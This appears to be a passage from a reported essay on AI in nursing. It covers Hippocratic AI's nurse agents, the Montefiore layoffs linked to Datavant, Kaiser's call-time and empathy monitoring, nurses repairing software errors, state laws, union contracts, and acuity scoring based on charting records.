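*National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (National Nurses United, a union, 2024) describes a promotional video in which an AI "nurse" called Rachel talks about medicines and recovery with a patient who has just gone home after an appendix operation. The chipmaker Nvidia made the video to announce a partnership with Hippocratic AI, whose agents cost $9 an hour to run.

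The companies have done most of the testing. Hippocratic AI recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 doctors to pose as patients and rate the agent in a 2024 evaluation. This is a reasonable way to find dangerous errors before real patients encounter them. But a nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and how to describe them, and she isn't ill, frightened or hard of hearing. In *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, the AI Now Institute complains that there is still little independent evaluation of how healthcare AI works in practice. The institute campaigns against the power of AI companies, but this complaint seems fair.

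The patients who most need a call may also be the hardest for an agent to help. In the Associated Press article *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, nursing researcher Roschelle Fritz points out that very sick people account for most of the care in the United States and questions whether chatbots suit them. The article also describes an avatar from the company Xoltar that talks with patients and detects their facial expressions. Patients in early tests talked to it for about 14 minutes, which suggests they were willing to talk but doesn't show that it helped them.

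Safety depends largely on when the agent passes a patient to a nurse. It can do so when the patient asks for a person or mentions a symptom on a list of danger signs. A California union leader, quoted by Local News Matters, described a hypothetical failure of software that sorts written messages. A heart patient asks for more nitroglycerin because of "some type of chest discomfort", and the software treats this as a routine refill request. A current language model would probably detect the chest discomfort. A harder case is a man who mentions no symptom and says he is fine, but asks twice whether he really has to keep taking the tablets.

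Before buying such a system, a hospital should know how often the system fails to refer patients who need a nurse. This can't be measured from call recordings alone, because some patients will never have mentioned the problem. The hospital could have nurses phone a random sample of patients the next day, without seeing the agent's notes, and compare what the nurses and the agent found out.

### Twelve posts at Montefiore

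In July 2026, Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, cut 12 registered nursing jobs. The nurses' union said AI was replacing them. Much of the publicity presented the cuts as a machine taking over human care, so it matters what work the nurses did.

The twelve nurses laid off at Montefiore worked in utilization review. *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (Bronx Times, 2026) describes the job as reading patients' files to check that care is medically necessary and that insurance covers it, so that the hospital gets paid. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, says they also reviewed insurers' refusals and argued for patients' treatment (*The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!*, 2026).

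Some details suggest the nurses had more contact with patients. In *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, Hughes (2026) gives their title as Care Transitions Clinical Coordinators. In *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), TechSpot reports that Marilyn Shuler, who lost her job after 39 years at the hospital, said her work often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning. TechSpot doesn't specify who these discussions were with.

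On this evidence, the case is mainly about what Allen calls organising work. If the replacement does this work badly, a patient may miss an operation because nobody persuaded the insurer to pay for it. That could be worse for the patient than missing a few minutes of reassurance, but it is a different kind of loss. The union's president said that AI should never replace "real human caring from a nurse", but that phrase poorly describes most of what these 12 nurses did.

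The two sides also disagree about what replaced the nurses. In February, the nurses returned from a 41-day strike and found that they had to use a Datavant tool that speeds up sending patients' information to insurers. Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026) reports that they thought the tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike. But they had to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal, and in late May the hospital gave them 45 days' notice.

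Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and denied replacing staff with Datavant. A spokesperson described the tool as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" but did not say whether it used AI. Datavant describes itself on its website as an AI platform.

Perhaps the more important disagreement is whether the work was paperwork. Ajita Mathew, a nurse at the hospital, told the Bronx Times that management had described someone clicking on the relevant items in a patient's chart and sending them to the insurer. Shuler said most of her cases were complex and "don't fit a template". If both accounts are accurate, the new process reproduces the part of the job that produces documents but omits the judgement about how to argue a difficult case. We would expect this kind of omission if the records argument is right. But Mathew was describing the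 hospital's plan second-hand, and management may have arranged for someone else to handle the difficult cases. Comparing how often insurers refused to pay before and after July would be more informative than either side's statements.

### Call times and empathy scores at Kaiser

Nurses on the telephone advice lines of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, do a good deal of emotional labour. Nobody has replaced them, but seven current and former nurses complained in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) that the way Kaiser measures their work makes it harder to comfort people.

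They said that managers routinely criticise nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call length affects their monthly performance scores. One nurse spoke to an elderly woman who cared for her daughter and had just been diagnosed with terminal cancer. At first the nurse thought the woman was suicidal, then realised she was in shock and needed to talk. The nurse wanted to stay on the line and comfort her but held back for fear of a reprimand. Another nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed with a suicidal man for more than an hour until the police arrived, knowing the call would raise her average call length for weeks.

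Kaiser denies the nurses' central claim. A spokesperson said the company "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" or enforce limits on call time, and that people review the results of any monitoring tools. Seven nurses' accounts can't show how common the practice is among the roughly 1,000 in the union's call centres, but three of the seven gave their names and described their own evaluations or performance meetings they had attended as union representatives.

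The nurses said that in 2024 Kaiser also tested software that rated voices on calls for empathy and tone. One said the software "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". Kaiser would not discuss the test, which ended that November after nurses petitioned against it. Managers told the union that the program might return.

If the nurses are right, Kaiser was measuring how kind they sounded while discouraging the long calls that kindness can require. A nurse could do well on both measures by sounding warm and ending calls quickly. Hospitals that start counting emotional work may therefore not protect it. One nurse also stopped joking with patients because the calls were recorded and humour wasn't in the script, although the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) has listed humour as an intervention for decades.

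Nurses also have less time to recover between calls. They used to get about ten minutes to finish their notes or collect themselves after a hard call, but now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. There is no direct evidence that any of this has harmed patients. When journalists asked the state regulator in 2024 for complaints about call times at Kaiser, it had none. But patients can't complain about comfort that a nurse decided not to offer, and nurses seldom learn what happens after a call ends.

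Employers also monitor workers outside call centres. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* that 65 per cent of hospital nursing staff surveyed said their employer tracked their behaviour.

### Who repairs the mistakes

Pugh argues that automation leaves staff to repair what it breaks. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, is the most detailed recent collection of such complaints. Wells and Park asked nurses in focus groups which AI tools they encountered, added others from industry and news sources, and refined the list in a workshop. They then looked closely at a scheduling system, a patient-monitoring device and charting software.

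The report opens with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse whose night Wells and Park put together from the experiences of several nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI. She corrects errors in automated summaries of patients' charts, and a confused patient throws a shoe at the screen where an AI nurse is trying to discharge him. Because the story is a composite, it can't show whether any nurse has had such a shift or how often such shifts happen.

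Their more specific findings concern software in use, including the scheduling system Timpani. According to 格隆汇 (2026), *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”*, a Chinese news brief on the report, nurses complained that Timpani had given staff six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of nurses. Union nurses made these complaints to an advocacy group in focus groups, which can establish that such failures happen but not how often.

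Other nurses describe repair work that took up their time or put them at risk. ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* quotes a nurse named Breslin, whose hospital had introduced an automated report to replace the conversation nurses used to have when a patient moved from the emergency department to another unit. He once walked into a patient's room without a mask because the report had omitted that the patient had COVID, which he could have asked about in a conversation. The designers had apparently treated the handover as a transfer of information, and did not allow for the questions that help one nurse discover what another forgot to mention.

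E. C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser, told National Nurses United that he could spend nearly an hour following up false alarms from an early warning system. He finds the really sick patients by asking other nurses if they have any concerns, which is an informal version of the worry score.

In November 2026 an Ohio hospital announced that it would replace dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors and alert the nurses. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, the hospital says the new technology will bring information closer to the bedside. A local online commenter who had talked to several nurses there expected it to give nurses more work. Both could be right, because a nurse who receives every alarm directly also has to decide which to ignore.

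These cases support Pugh's claim about who deals with the mistakes, but they don't show that fixing them usually takes up all the time the software saves. Some trained users say they save more than an hour a day, and fewer patients died on wards that displayed CONCERN's warnings. Several of the worst examples also involve scheduling software and older alarm systems rather than language-based systems. A fair estimate would subtract the time spent on repairs from the time saved, which is difficult because the person who saves time may not be the one who makes the repairs. At Breslin's hospital, a study that timed the emergency nurse would have counted the minutes saved on the handover but missed the risk Breslin ran afterwards.

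### Laws and contracts

Several American states now regulate how healthcare AI presents itself. Besides the California and Illinois laws that Kimani discusses, a 2025 Oregon law allows only humans to use nursing titles such as "registered nurse".

Another California rule applies to telephone agents and portal messages. Since January 2025, a hospital that uses generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters has had to tell them so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional reviews the message first. A patient may therefore never learn that software drafted a sympathetic reply, although the labelling experiments suggest that many would want to know.

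Most of these laws regulate what a system is called and what patients are told about it. A hospital in Oregon can't call its telephone agent a nurse, but it can call it a "care assistant" and have it make the same calls. The laws protect patients from one kind of deception but do little to preserve the time a nurse might spend comforting them.

Rules about monitoring staff vary more. The European Union's AI Act has banned most software that infers workers' emotions from their voices or faces since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, so Kaiser's test would probably be illegal there. In July 2026, California lawmakers were considering a similar ban and a bill to protect nurses and doctors who override automated recommendations. In 2025, they passed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems to judge their performance,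 but the governor vetoed it.

Unions have tried to get stronger protection through contracts. After their strike, the Montefiore nurses won a clause that requires the hospital to meet the union to avoid the effects if "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing. The nurses have filed a grievance because they say no such meeting took place. Hughes reports that hospital executives say the clause may not apply because they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses.

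That answer shows a weakness in the wording. A clause that applies only to AI lets an employer argue about what counts as AI, and an employer that buys a service from another company may not know how the work gets done. A clause that applied whenever the hospital moved nurses' work to software or an outside company would be safer.

Other nurses have also been bargaining over AI. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won protections in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). The Almanac reports that Kaiser nurses planned pickets at 22 facilities to demand safe staffing and a say in how their employer tests and introduces AI. Few of them want to ban AI outright. *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that National Nurses United is more outspoken than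 most American unions but still open to AI that helps its members. Shuler asked Montefiore to keep a licensed nurse on the final review and use AI to support staff.

### Whether employers plan from records

The records argument assumes that managers use descriptions of the job, such as records and task lists, to decide what to automate. The evidence for this used to be thin, consisting mainly of Nardi's account of telephone operators and some interviews in Slovenia. There is now much better evidence that hospitals use records to decide how many nurses to put on a shift.

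Many American hospitals use software from Epic or Oracle that scores how much care each patient needs. National Nurses United explains that the software analyses what nurses have charted every four to five hours and uses it to predict staffing for the next shift. VCPost's *San Francisco Nurses March to Oppose Hospitals’ Use of Unproven AI* (2024) describes the same process at Kaiser, where nurses said they had more input under the old system.

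Nurses complain that these scores leave out much of what they do. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a Kaiser nurse in San Francisco, told National Nurses United that she teaches patients throughout their stay, but the software credits her for it only when a patient is being discharged. The union also says such systems don't account for the time nurses spend on compassionate care. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) reports that preparing chemotherapy is left out too, so the omissions aren't limited to emotional work.

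In the union's survey of 2,300 members, about half said their workplace used algorithms to score patients' needs, and about two thirds said the scores didn't match their own assessment. Members who were annoyed with the software may have been more likely to answer. In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse. The creep of AI in our hospitals*, an intensive care nurse says that nurses used to point to a patient's score to argue that he was too sick for them to look after anyone else. They lost that argument when the new software produced scores that nobody understood.

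Using records to set staffing levels could also make a shortage worse. De Marinis and colleagues found that Italian nurses recorded a smaller share of their work on busy days. If the same is true in hospitals that use this software, the scores will underestimate patients' needs most when nurses are busiest, and the next shift may be understaffed too. Nobody in these reports has tested this, but a hospital could test it by comparing the scores with observers' counts on quiet and busy days.

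There is less evidence about which nursing tasks to automate than about how many nurses to put on a shift. Montefiore described the work it was changing as paperwork, while the nurses described it as clinical judgement. Designers often start from steps that somebody can list. In University of California Health's *Writing new history*, an emergency nurse manager praises a tool that "captures the process steps" nurses already carry out and prompts them when they lose their place. A list of steps works well for the tasks she was describing, such as setting up a drip, but would work less well for deciding whether to ask a patient about her husband.

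Some employers do consult nurses. According to McKinsey, frontline nurses led the introduction of Mercy Health's software. This seems unusual, since only 8 per cent of nurses in Incredible Health's survey said frontline staff were always included in choosing AI tools. Pearson (2026), in *As AI becomes integral to nursing, AI involvement becomes key*, reports that one nurse in five has had AI tools introduced into their work without notice. Planners who don't consult nurses need another source for their idea of the job, and records are the easiest one. The premise is therefore well supported for staffing and plausible for automation, though not for every hospital.

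New software may soon change what the records contain. The newsletter RN Forward describes a system that the Mayo Clinic and Abridge are developing to record nurses as they assess and talk with patients. Hospital managers would still decide whether to use the recorded conversations to plan staffing. Kaiser already records its nurses' calls, so its managers could have listened to the nurse's call with the woman with terminal cancer. If the nurses' account is right, the managers were more likely to look at how long the call took.
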